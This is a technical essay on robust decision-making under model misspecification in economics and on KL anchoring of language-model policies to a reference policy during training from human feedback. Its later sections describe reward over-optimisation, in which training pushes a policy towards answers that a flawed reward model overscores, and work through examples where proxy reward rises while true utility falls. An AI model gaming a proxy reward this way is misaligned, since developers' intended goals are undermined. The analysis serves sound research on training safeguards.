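# Robustness to model misspecification in economics and what it implies for anchoring AI policies to a reference model

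## Background: a trusted model, a measure of distance and two uses for it

A decision is robust to model misspecification if it still works tolerably well when the model behind it is wrong in a way that nobody could have written down beforehand. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1990s, mostly in a tradition that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent began. Their decision maker starts from a single probability model, the reference model, and imagines an adversary who distorts it. KL divergence, or relative entropy, measures the size of the distortion.

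AI developers use the same quantity for a different purpose. When they train a language model to score well on a reward, they often keep it close to an earlier version, the reference policy, and measure the gap in KL divergence. Anyone who sets such an anchor, or decides how much to rely on one, would like to know whether the economists' results carry over.

### Two models that are approximately right

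A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. Central banks use such models all the time. In December 2021, the staff of the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area) published an inflation projection that was off by almost 8 percentage points by the end of 2022.

To find the reasons, Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, reran one of the bank's forecasting models from December 2021 with the energy and food prices that actually followed. Those prices explained about 70% of the model's inflation error for the last quarter of 2022. Most of that was bad luck, mainly the war in Ukraine. The rest of the error came from other prices, which the model underpredicted, perhaps because it passed too little of the rise in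 energy costs on to them. When they strengthened the link between energy costs and other prices, the average error in core inflation (inflation without energy and food) fell by about 60%. The original link may have been about right for the modest shocks of the past but too weak for a very large one.

The AI case is similar. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and writes by drawing one token after another. Its developers want good answers but have no formula for them, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true utility, or what the developers actually want.

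The two mostly agree on ordinary answers, which is why the reward model is useful, but they diverge under hard optimisation. Practitioners call the result over-optimisation. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, lists some symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and easy-to-follow mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

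The central bank knows it wants inflation near its target but distrusts the probabilities it uses, whereas the AI developer distrusts the payoff function.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

A forecaster can be uncertain about next year's inflation and also about whether the forecasting model makes sense. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, classifies kinds of uncertainty using a scheme from Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. An urn illustrates the scheme. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion.

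A bet on red involves only risk: its chance of winning is exactly one third. A bet on black involves ambiguity. Its chance lies anywhere between zero and two thirds, but one of 61 possible compositions of the urn is the true one, and the bettor can list them all. Many people prefer red to black here, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black justifies both choices, since the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. (If black has probability *b*, "red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − *b*, which falls short of two thirds only when *b* exceeds one third.)

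Misspecification is the possibility that none of the models on the list is correct. For example, someone may have miscounted and the urn holds 35 red balls, or it may hold a green one. Every model on the list would be misspecified in either case. But all the models give some probability to drawing a red ball and none gives any to drawing a green one, a difference that matters a great deal later.

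*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of choice under this third kind of doubt. Its decision maker has a set of structured models, each with a substantive rationale, such as several competing models of the climate, and fears that none is correct. She therefore adds unstructured models, which are statistical distortions of the structured ones and have no such rationale. Nobody believes in any one of these, and Simone Cerreia-Vioglio told Orlando in *When Models Are Wrong* that "we wouldn't use them to forecast GDP or interest rates". She uses them to assess how badly a decision could fail if the structured models are wrong.

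Doubt of this kind changes behaviour in a way that plain risk may not. Under textbook assumptions (quadratic losses, linear dynamics, normally distributed shocks), larger shocks make the expected result worse but do not change the best decision rule. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) shows that when the decision maker also distrusts the model's dynamics, the rule depends on the size of the shocks. In *Robustness* (2026), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, Pill argued that the uncertainties of recent years go well beyond the textbook framework. Pill favoured policies that keep inflation near target across a wide range of scenarios over a policy that is best in only one.

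The same categories apply to reward models. A developer who trains five of them and assumes that one is right, without knowing which, faces ambiguity. If all five learned from raters who favour long, confident answers, the developer faces misspecification, and comparing the models will not reveal it.

### KL divergence, support and tails

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of P from Q is

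KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, with the average taken under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a bank's reference model gives high inflation next year a probability of 0.1 and low inflation 0.9, while a new model gives each 0.5. Then

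KL(new‖reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

In the other order the answer is different:

KL(reference‖new) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats.

The order matters because the first distribution does the averaging. KL(new‖reference) is large when the new distribution puts real weight on something the reference considers very unlikely. KL(reference‖new) is large when the new distribution neglects something the reference considers likely. The gap widens as the reference probability of high inflation shrinks, with the new model held at 0.5 and 0.5:

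| Reference probability of high inflation | KL(new‖reference), nats | KL(reference‖new), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

In the middle column, making high inflation a thousand times less likely under the reference adds only about 3.5 nats to the divergence. If the reference gives high inflation a probability of exactly zero, the divergence is infinite.

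The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. A new distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to a reference if it gives probability zero to everything that has probability zero under the reference. KL(new‖reference) can be finite only if this condition holds, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues include the condition in their definition of a divergence, so a model that violates it incurs an infinite penalty. In the urn example, a model with 35 red balls is a small, finite distance from the models on the list, while a model that gives positive probability to drawing a green ball is infinitely far from all of them.

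The condition applies in only one direction. If the reference gives high inflation a one in ten chance and the new model rules it out, KL(new‖reference) is just ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The divergence becomes infinite, however, if the new model adds an outcome that the reference excludes. In KL(reference‖new), dropping an outcome makes the divergence infinite, while adding one does not. Many writers call one order "forward" and the other "reverse", but the labels depend on which distribution the writer regards as the target, so it is safer to write the order out.

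Rare events raise a further problem that depends on the size of outcomes as well as their probability. A quantity is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high level falls at least as fast as some exponential as the level rises, as with the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as with the power laws that often fit insurance losses and large fortunes. This matters for KL methods because their solutions involve the average of an exponential of the payoff. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive such a solution on the condition that this average is finite, which may not hold with heavy tails.

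### How training from human feedback uses the measure

Training begins with a reference policy. "Policy" is the usual word for anything that chooses actions, and for a language model the actions are the tokens it writes. The reference policy is most often a model that developers have already taught to follow instructions, though it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. (Lambert calls it the reference model, as most AI writers do. The name "reference policy" keeps it apart from the model that an economist's decision maker distrusts.)

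The second step produces the reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. According to Lambert, most reward models have no other safeguard against fitting their data too closely.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this step pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake.

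The fourth ingredient, the KL term, works inside the third step. For each prompt x, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy‖reference policy),

where y is an answer drawn from the policy, r is the proxy reward and β is the price in reward of one nat of divergence. Some developers fix a budget of nats instead of a price. KL anchoring covers both versions. To estimate the divergence, the training software runs each generated answer through both models, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, and takes the difference. The average of that difference over many answers approaches the KL.

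The table above can be used to work out how much reward a change in the policy must bring to offset the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the policy raises the probability of one from 0.001 to 0.5. Average reward must then rise by at least 2.76β to offset the penalty.

The term is meant partly to preserve the reference policy's style and general competence, which training on a narrow reward could easily erode. It is also meant to keep the policy where the reward model is most trustworthy. The reward model's training comparisons usually involve answers much like those the reference policy writes, so its scores deserve the most trust on similar answers. A policy that stays close to the reference has fewer chances to find bad answers that score well. This relies on the hope that the reward model's errors lie mostly far from the reference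 policy, and nothing in the formula measures true utility.

### Two lineages

The economic use of the idea comes from control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system subject to disturbances. In 1973 Jacobson put a controller's objective inside an exponential, so that bad outcomes counted for more than their probabilities alone would warrant, and connected the resulting rule to a game against an opponent who picks the disturbances. Peter Whittle extended this "risk-sensitive" control. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* recounts that Hansen and co-authors reinterpreted the exponential in 1999 as a preference for robustness, so that what had looked like an unusual dislike of risk could equally be doubt about the model. Hansen and Sargent later formulated what economists now call multiplier preferences, in which the adversary incurs a fixed penalty per nat for distorting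 the reference model. Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, applied the approach to the committee that sets American interest rates, whose published forecasts had proved less accurate than those of its own staff. They argued that the committee's numbers were worst-case scenarios, made by tilting the staff's forecasts towards bad outcomes, and were never meant to be the more accurate forecasts. Their small model of the economy can reproduce the pattern, so this explanation is possible, but the model does not show that the committee members reasoned that way.

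This use of a reference model has a shorter history in AI. In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a neural network to continue melodies, then trained it further on rewards drawn from music theory, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original network's distribution. They wanted tunes that obeyed the rules and still resembled the music in the data. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used the same kind of penalty when they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early large language model, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons of text. According to Lambert, KL control quickly became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models, and most implementations of training from human feedback use it as of 2026, though that doesn't mean every training run needs it.

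### The claim to test

If the reference model gives the green ball zero probability, the economist's adversary faces an infinite KL penalty for proposing a model in which it can be drawn. The adversary therefore never proposes one, and the decision maker never prepares for the green ball. Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that KL anchoring guards only against errors inside the reference's support. The inference needs care, because the KL term in AI training restrains the policy rather than an adversary.

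The economists' construction therefore comes first, followed by the AI version, which reverses the roles. Three checks then test the claim on behaviour to which the reference policy gives little or no probability, on situations unlike those it was built for, and on rare outcomes with very large payoffs or losses. The results affect how strong to make the anchor and what to add to it or use instead.

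## How economists make a decision robust: multiplier and constraint preferences

Let q be the decision maker's reference model, p the model the adversary replaces it with, and u the utility of a plan, which depends on the outcome. Without a limit on p, the adversary would give probability one to the worst outcome. The two standard criteria set this limit differently.

Under multiplier preferences the adversary may choose any model but pays θ per nat. The value of a plan is

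V(θ) = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ · KL(p‖q) },

where E_p[u] is average utility under p. The formula credits the payment to the decision maker. A low θ makes distortion cheap, so it expresses strong distrust of the reference model. As θ grows without limit, the value approaches ordinary expected utility under q.

Under constraint preferences the adversary pays nothing but has a budget of η nats:

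K(η) = min of E_p[u] over all p with KL(p‖q) ≤ η.

This is a special case of max-min expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The rule ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over a set of models, but doesn't specify how to choose the set. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, see a practical advantage in the KL version because one trusted model and one number determine the whole set.

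### Deriving the worst case

With a finite list of outcomes s, the adversary in the multiplier problem minimises

Σ p(s) · u(s) + θ · Σ p(s) · ln[p(s) / q(s)].

Start by rewriting u(s) as −θ · ln[exp(−u(s)/θ)], which leaves its value unchanged. The two sums now combine into one:

θ · Σ p(s) · ln[ p(s) / (q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ)) ].

The terms q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ) do not generally add up to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Their sum is Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)], and dividing by it gives

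p\*(s) = q(s) · exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z.

Putting Z · p\*(s) into the denominator turns the adversary's objective into

θ · KL(p‖p\*) − θ · ln Z.

The adversary controls only the first term, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*. So the worst-case model is p\*, and the value of the plan is −θ · ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

This reweighting, called exponential tilting, multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially as utility falls, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (LPH and TJS, 2016) describe the result as a statistical version of Murphy's law, in which whatever can go wrong becomes more likely to go wrong. An outcome with probability zero stays at zero, which matters for the check on support, and the formula breaks down if Z is infinite, which matters for the check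 on tails.

### A loss of 10 with probability 0.05

Suppose a plan loses 10 with reference probability 0.05 and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected utility is −0.5. With θ = 5, the tilting factor is exp(10/5) = 7.39 for the loss and 1 for no loss, so

Z = 0.05 · 7.39 + 0.95 = 1.319.

The worst-case probability of the loss is 0.369/1.319, or about 0.28. The distortion measures

KL(p\*‖q) = 0.28 · ln(0.28/0.05) + 0.72 · ln(0.72/0.95) = 0.283 nats,

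and the robust value is −5 · ln(1.319) = −1.39. The definition gives the same answer: expected utility under the worst case is −2.80, and the adversary pays 5 · 0.283 = 1.41.

Suppose we instead limit the adversary to a KL divergence of 0.283 nats from the reference model. With only two outcomes, the adversary chooses just the probability of the loss. The KL divergence rises as that probability increases from 0.05 and reaches 0.283 at 0.28, so the worst-case model is the same as before. The plan's value is now −2.80, because no KL penalty is added to the expected payoff.

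There is no adversary in the formula −θ · ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)]. Someone who trusts the reference model completely, but ranks plans by the average of −exp(−u/θ) instead of the average of u, makes exactly the same choices. This is the risk-sensitive control of Jacobson and Whittle. When θ is large, the value is close to

E_q[u] − Var_q(u) / (2θ),

which is the ordinary expected value less a charge for variance. The variance in the example is 4.75. At θ = 100 the exact formula and the approximation both give about −0.52. At θ = 5 the approximation gives −0.975, well short of the true −1.39, because the exponential weighs large losses much more heavily than variance does.

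Doubt about the model and dislike of risk thus lead to the same choices here, but the interpretation matters when someone has to pick θ. If θ represents doubt, economists can judge whether the worst-case model is a believable alternative by checking how easily they could distinguish it from the reference model using data. They have no such check if θ represents dislike of risk.

### A fixed price or a fixed set of models

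The two criteria are linked in the way that a price is linked to a quantity:

V(θ) = min over η of { K(η) + θη } and K(η) = max over θ of { V(θ) − θη }.

Mathematicians call such a pair Legendre transforms. In the example, −2.80 + 5 · 0.283 gives back −1.39. The parameter θ is also the rate at which expected utility falls as the budget grows. Raising the budget by 0.01 nats lets the adversary move the probability of the loss from 0.280 to 0.285, which lowers expected utility by 0.05, or 5 per nat.

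Hansen and colleagues prove that the link still holds when the decision maker also chooses the plan. For every budget, some value of the penalty θ leads to the same decision. To go from θ to a budget, they also need the outcome to be the same whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first. The link is useful in practice because the multiplier problem is much easier to solve. Hansen and Sargent suggest solving it for a trial value of θ, computing how many nats the worst case uses, and trying another θ if that number differs from the intended budget.

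The two criteria are still different preferences, because the penalty θ that matches a given budget η depends on the plan. Someone who holds θ fixed and someone who holds η fixed agree about the plan used to match the two values, but they can disagree about other plans. In the table, only the size of the loss differs from before.

| Loss, with reference probability 0.05 | Worst-case probability at θ = 5 | KL used, nats | Multiplier value | Worst-case probability at η = 0.283 | Constraint value |
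|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.001 | −0.06 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.283 | −1.39 | 0.28 | −2.80 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 1.66 | −6.51 | 0.28 | −5.60 |

When the penalty per unit of distortion is fixed, the adversary distorts the model very little if little is at stake and heavily if a lot is. If total distortion is capped instead, the set of models stays the same whatever the stakes, and the value is proportional to the loss.

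This difference can reverse a ranking. A decision maker with θ = 5 faces a choice between a sure loss of 6 and a 5% chance of losing 20. She values the gamble at −6.51, so she takes the sure loss. If the stakes are halved, to a sure loss of 3 or a 5% chance of losing 10, she values the gamble at −1.39 and takes it. Under constraint preferences, halving the stakes never changes the ranking, so no budget η can reproduce both choices.

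Insurance shows the same contrast in an actual decision. Suppose each unit of cover against the loss of 10 costs 0.10 and pays 1 if the loss occurs. Under the reference model a unit pays 0.05 on average, so someone who trusts the model buys none. With θ = 5 she buys 6.26 units. Each unit leaves the adversary less to gain from making the loss more likely, so the worst-case probability falls as she buys, and she stops when it has dropped from 0.28 to the price of 0.10. With η = 0.283 the worst-case probability stays at 0.28 as long as any of the loss remains uninsured, and she covers all of it. (The price that matches this budget is then no longer 5. It is zero, because a fully insured person has nothing to fear from a bigger budget.)

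LPH and TJS find constraint preferences more interesting than multiplier preferences. A budget in nats has a direct statistical meaning, whereas a sensible θ depends on the utility function, the available plans and the reference model. The bottom row of the table shows that a θ that represents mild doubt in one setting can represent extreme doubt in another.

### Decisions over time

In a dynamic problem the adversary can distort the model again and again. Hansen and colleagues describe the state of the economy, x, by the equation

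dx = μ dt + σ dB,

where μ is the expected rate of change, σ is the volatility and dB is a random shock with mean zero. An adversary with a finite number of nats can do only one thing to this model, which is to give the shock a mean of h per unit of time. (Changing the volatility would take infinitely many nats, a point for the section on support.) This drift distortion uses h²/2 nats per unit of time.

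Write V′ for the change in the value of the future when x rises by one unit. At every moment the adversary chooses h to minimise

θh²/2 + hσV′,

the payment plus the effect on the decision maker. The minimum is at h = −σV′/θ, and it lowers her value by (σV′)²/(2θ) per unit of time. That is the variance of her future value divided by 2θ, so in continuous time the variance charge is exact and no longer an approximation.

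Suppose x is inflation above target, each extra percentage point lowers the value of the future by 3, σ is one point and θ is 10. The worst-case shock then has a mean of 0.3 points a year instead of zero. If high inflation does more damage at the margin than moderate inflation does, V′ grows in size with x, and the adversary chooses a larger mean shock when inflation is already high. Inflation that returns quickly to target in the reference model then returns slowly in the worst case. The modeller doesn't have to list slow adjustment as a possibility, because the single parameter θ covers it along with many other errors in dynamics.

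Hansen and colleagues discount future relative entropy, measured in nats, at the same rate as future utility. Hansen and Sargent explain that otherwise an adversary with a fixed entropy budget would use it up early, when utility counts most, and the fear of misspecification would fade. Discounting also admits models that unlimited data would eventually rule out but a finite record might not, so an impatient decision maker can keep worrying about them.

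With a budget, the adversary must also decide how much to save. Hansen and colleagues call the unspent part continuation entropy. Leaving discounting aside, the rule for two periods is

η = KL of the first-period probabilities + Σ p(i) · r(i),

where p(i) is the distorted probability of event i and r(i) is the amount that remains for distorting what follows it.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider objected that a decision maker with such a budget may abandon her own plan. This can happen because the formula weights distortions by p(i), so nats saved for an improbable event use little of the budget. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) sets out a two-period case. With a budget of 0.05 nats and a first-period event with reference probability 0.025, the adversary can put up to 2 nats into distorting what follows the event if it leaves that probability alone.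 Cutting the probability to 0.001 raises the limit to about 29 nats, and cutting it to 0.0001 raises it to about 250. The limit grows without bound as the probability approaches zero.

This matters little beforehand, because the event carries so little weight. But suppose it happens, and the decision maker again looks for the worst case among all her original models. Some of those models allow almost anything to follow, so she may act far more cautiously than she had planned.

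Epstein and Schneider's remedy is to require a "rectangular" set of models. The decision maker specifies a separate set of one-step probabilities for every date and situation, and the full set includes every combination of them. A smaller distortion at one date then cannot make room for a larger one at another. For KL budgets, however, this creates a worse problem, because the rectangular set can be far larger than the original. Hansen and Sargent show that the smallest rectangular set containing all the models within a budget of 0.05 nats places no limit on what may follow any event with a reference probability below about 0.049. In continuous time, the enlarged set includes every model that the drift distortions can produce.

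Hansen and Sargent gave their own answer in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) and in the paper with Turmuhambetova and Williams. At a later date, the adversary inherits the continuation entropy set aside for the event that occurred. It may not distort the probabilities of events that have already happened, because Hansen and Sargent saw "very little appeal" in allowing that. Under this rule, the decision maker follows through on her plan. The journal version of the joint paper (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) therefore calls the robust rules dynamically consistent "in a useful sense".

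They concede that the answer requires commitment. The inherited budget depends on the plan under consideration and on events that never occurred, so nobody can work it out from the past alone. They reply that limits fixed in advance for every date also require commitment, and that neither side explains where it comes from. That seems fair, but the decision maker must still keep track of a budget that is awkward to calculate. A constant θ avoids this problem because multiplier preferences are dynamically consistent by construction. Partly for this reason, Hansen and Sargent's 2022 paper expresses fear of misspecification with a penalty rather than a budget. The constraint still has one advantage, which is that η keeps its meaning from one problem to the next and θ does not.

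### Axioms, and more than one structured model

Decision theorists want to know what pattern of choices each criterion amounts to. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini characterised a broad family, variational preferences, in which the value of a plan is

min over p of { E_p[u] + c(p) }

for some cost function c. Setting c(p) = θ · KL(p‖q) gives multiplier preferences. A cost of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives max-min expected utility, which includes constraint preferences.

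The axioms differ on the halving example. Gilboa and Schmeidler require that a person's preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure outcome, for example by tossing a coin between each option and losing nothing. Multiplier preferences violate this requirement, as the choices at θ = 5 showed. Maccheroni and his co-authors require only that changing the sure outcome should not change the preference if the proportions of the mixture stay the same. In 2011 Tomasz Strzalecki identified the further behaviour that distinguishes multiplier preferences from the rest of the family.

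All of this assumes one reference model. With a set Q of structured models, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues measure the distance from an unstructured model p to the nearest member of the set:

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ · min over q in Q of KL(p‖q) }.

This is easier to compute than it looks. Swapping the two minimisations gives

V = min over q in Q of { −θ · ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)] },

so one runs the multiplier calculation for each structured model and keeps the lowest value. The unstructured models form what they call a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

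Suppose the loss of 10 has probability 0.05 under one structured model and 0.10 under another. Someone who is sure that one of the models is right, and who prepares for the worse one, values the plan at −1. Someone who fears that both are wrong, with θ = 5, values it at −1.39 under the first model and −2.47 under the second, and takes the lower value. The worst-case probability of the loss is now 0.45. Ambiguity about which model to use lowers the plan's value from −0.5 to −1, and fear of misspecification lowers it further to −2.47.

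To justify the formula, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the decision maker two rankings. The first is her considered judgement, which they call her mental preference. It places one plan above another only if the multiplier value is at least as high under every structured model, so she often cannot rank two plans. For example, the plan above is better than a sure loss of 2 under the first model (−1.39) but worse under the second (−2.47). She must still choose, so a second, complete ranking governs her behaviour. Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires her behaviour to follow her judgement whenever she has one. Caution requires her to take the sure outcome whenever she cannot judge the uncertain plan to be at least as good, so here she accepts the loss of 2. Together with conditions that give the structured models their special status, these axioms imply a criterion of the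 same form as the one above, with a general measure of distance in place of θ · KL.

In this theory, she fears misspecification only if her considered judgement violates the usual independence axiom, under which mixing two plans with any third plan leaves their ranking unchanged. If her judgement satisfied the axiom, she would trust the structured models fully and use max-min over Q. With KL as the measure, she still trusts them enough to be willing to bet on event A over event B if every structured model makes A at least as likely as B.

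Caution is the most debatable of the axioms, because it makes her evaluation of a plan depend only on the least favourable structured model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider dropping this axiom and averaging over the structured models. With equal weights the plan is worth −1.93, so she prefers it to the sure loss of 2. Each weight is then the probability that a given model is the best approximation in the set, not the probability that it is true, since she believes none of the models is true.

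### Sims's criticism and the Bayesian reading

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims attacked the whole approach as a guide to policy. His first complaint is that max-min behaviour can violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same when a yellow ball comes up, the size of that payment should not affect which bet a person prefers. The bettors in the urn example violate it because they preferred red to black but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", although the second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair.

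Sims warned that people who apply the rule separately to each choice can lose money for certain. For example, suppose a decision maker with the budget of 0.283 nats must choose between losing 10 if the event with probability 0.05 occurs and paying 2.79 now. She values the gamble at −2.80, so she pays. She then chooses between winning 10 if the same event occurs and receiving 0.01 now. Ruling out the event uses only 0.051 nats, so in the worst case she wins nothing, and she takes the 0.01. She has lost 2.78 for certain. If she had considered the two choices together, she would have noticed that taking both gambles would leave her exactly even.

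Multiplier preferences with a single reference model do not violate the principle, because they rank plans by the average of −exp(−u/θ) under q, which is expected utility with one fixed set of probabilities. At other prices, someone with these preferences could still lose on the pair of bets, but so could any risk-averse person who judged the bets separately. Constraint preferences can violate the principle, and so can preferences that take the minimum over a set Q.

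Sims accepted minimax calculations as a shortcut for finding beliefs that a policymaker might not have thought of, but wanted her to discard the results if those beliefs made no sense. Hansen and colleagues interpret the robust rule similarly. If it does not matter whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first, the robust decision is also optimal for someone who believes the worst-case model without doubt. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* lists this as "ex post Bayesian" expected utility. In the insurance example, a person convinced that the loss has probability 0.10 would find 6.26 units of cover as good as any other amount.

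That belief depends on the decision problem. The same decision maker acts as if the loss had probability 0.28 when she cannot insure and 0.10 when she can, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would use the same belief in both cases. The worst-case model is therefore best used as a check on a particular decision. Hansen and Sargent adopt this check from the statistician Irving Good, who held in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if the least favourable beliefs behind it are reasonable too. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, applied a similar check to four models used at the European Central Bank. They found the minimax policy and then worked out which weights on the models would justify it. The policy gave up only a moderate amount of expected performance, but the weights strongly favoured one model. A policymaker who thinks that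 model unlikely has a good reason to reject the policy.

Sims's other complaint is harder to answer. In the applications to monetary policy that he examined, economists took great care over the coefficients of a simplified model but treated much larger questions as settled, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether an economy could slide into a deflation that the central bank cannot stop.

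The way a model is written could hide even the effect of uncertain coefficients. In his simplest example, a policymaker wants the product ax to match a target y but does not know a exactly. If a has mean 1 and variance 0.25, the best choice is x = 0.8y, so a target of 10 calls for an action of 8. Economists usually write such models as deviations from a normal level, which here is 10. The uncertainty then changes only the response to departures from 10, so the action at the normal level stays at 10.

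A larger η would not fix any of this, because the adversary can make the shocks in the reference model more damaging but cannot add a mechanism that the equations and the objective leave out. Sims pointed out that all three applied papers he discussed ignored the lower limit of zero on nominal interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008.

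## Who chooses the distribution: the same formula with the roles reversed

Replace the adversary with a training algorithm and the economists' derivation goes through with one sign changed. Take a single prompt. Let π be the policy's distribution over answers y, π_ref the reference policy's, and r the proxy reward. KL anchoring maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Let Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)], where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. The same steps as before then lead to the tilted distribution

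π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes −β · KL(π‖π\*) + β · ln Z. It is highest when π equals π\*, and its value there is β · ln E_ref[exp(r/β)].

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier, assuming that the reference gives positive probability to everything the policy may do. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference" and notes that maximising the anchored objective is equivalent to minimising KL(policy‖π\*). Nobody can list every possible answer to compute Z, so in practice training uses sampled answers and only approaches π\*. The policy π\* approaches the reference as β grows without limit, and concentrates on the highest-scoring answers the reference can produce as β approaches zero.

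| | Multiplier preferences | KL anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the distribution | An imagined adversary | The training algorithm |
| What it ranges over | States of the world | The policy's own answers |
| Tilt | exp(−u/θ), towards low utility | exp(r/β), towards high proxy reward |
| Value | −θ · ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)], at most E_q[u] | β · ln E_ref[exp(r/β)], at least E_ref[r] |
| What the KL term restrains | The adversary's pessimism | The pursuit of proxy reward |

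Putting β = −θ into the right-hand value gives the left-hand one. Ortega and Lee (2014) treat the two as one formula in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Varying its parameter moves the value from the minimum of the payoffs through their average to the maximum.

A high penalty weight keeps the chosen distribution near the reference in both columns. However, an economist with a high θ trusts her reference model and takes few precautions, while a developer with a high β distrusts the proxy reward and takes many.

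### The same numbers, with the policy doing the tilting

Suppose the reference policy shows some behaviour with probability 0.05, the proxy reward for that behaviour is +10, and everything else scores zero. With β = 5, training raises the behaviour's probability to 0.28, just as the adversary did for the loss of 10. The trained policy is then 0.283 nats from the reference. Average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 2.80, and subtracting the KL penalty of 1.41 leaves an objective of 1.39.

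If the true utility of the behaviour is −10, the anchored policy is exactly the distribution that the economist's adversary would choose against someone who faced a loss of 10 with probability 0.05. Expected true utility falls from −0.5 to −2.8, and the anchor only limits how far training moves in the wrong direction.

This case is extreme because the proxy is the exact opposite of the true utility. If the proxy were right, the same shift would raise true utility from 0.5 to 2.8. Most reward models fall in between. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, with a proxy score and true utility of 5. Another 5% have the flaw above, with a proxy score of +10 and a true utility of −10. The rest are worth zero on both measures.

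| β | Probability of a good answer | Probability of the flaw | Average proxy reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 3.44 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 3.89 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 4.82 | 1.42 |

A little training helps because the proxy scores most answers correctly, but further training does harm because the exponential tilt puts more and more weight on answers whose scores are inflated by the flaw. Proxy reward keeps rising down the table, so it doesn't show when training starts to do harm.

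The economists' calculation gives a lower bound on a policy's expected true utility. In the example with two outcomes, an adversary with 0.283 nats cannot push expected utility below −2.80. A policy within 0.283 nats of the reference is one of the distributions that adversary could choose, so its expected true utility cannot be lower either, whatever reward it was trained on. Calculating the bound requires no assumption about the reward model's errors, but it does require knowing how bad the reference policy's rare behaviours are, which developers seldom know.

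### An adversary inside the penalty

There is a stronger case for calling the anchor robust. It rests on convex duality, a way of rewriting a penalty as the outcome of a contest, and the opponent in this contest alters the reward. Ortega and Lee proved the result for a single decision. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended it to sequences of decisions and to other penalties. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, then worked out which changes to the reward the opponent may make. (In the first and last of these papers, β stands for 1/β here.)

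Let Δr(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of answer y, with a negative value for an increase. The duality is

β · KL(π‖π_ref) = max over Δr of { E_π[Δr] − β · (E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] − 1) }.

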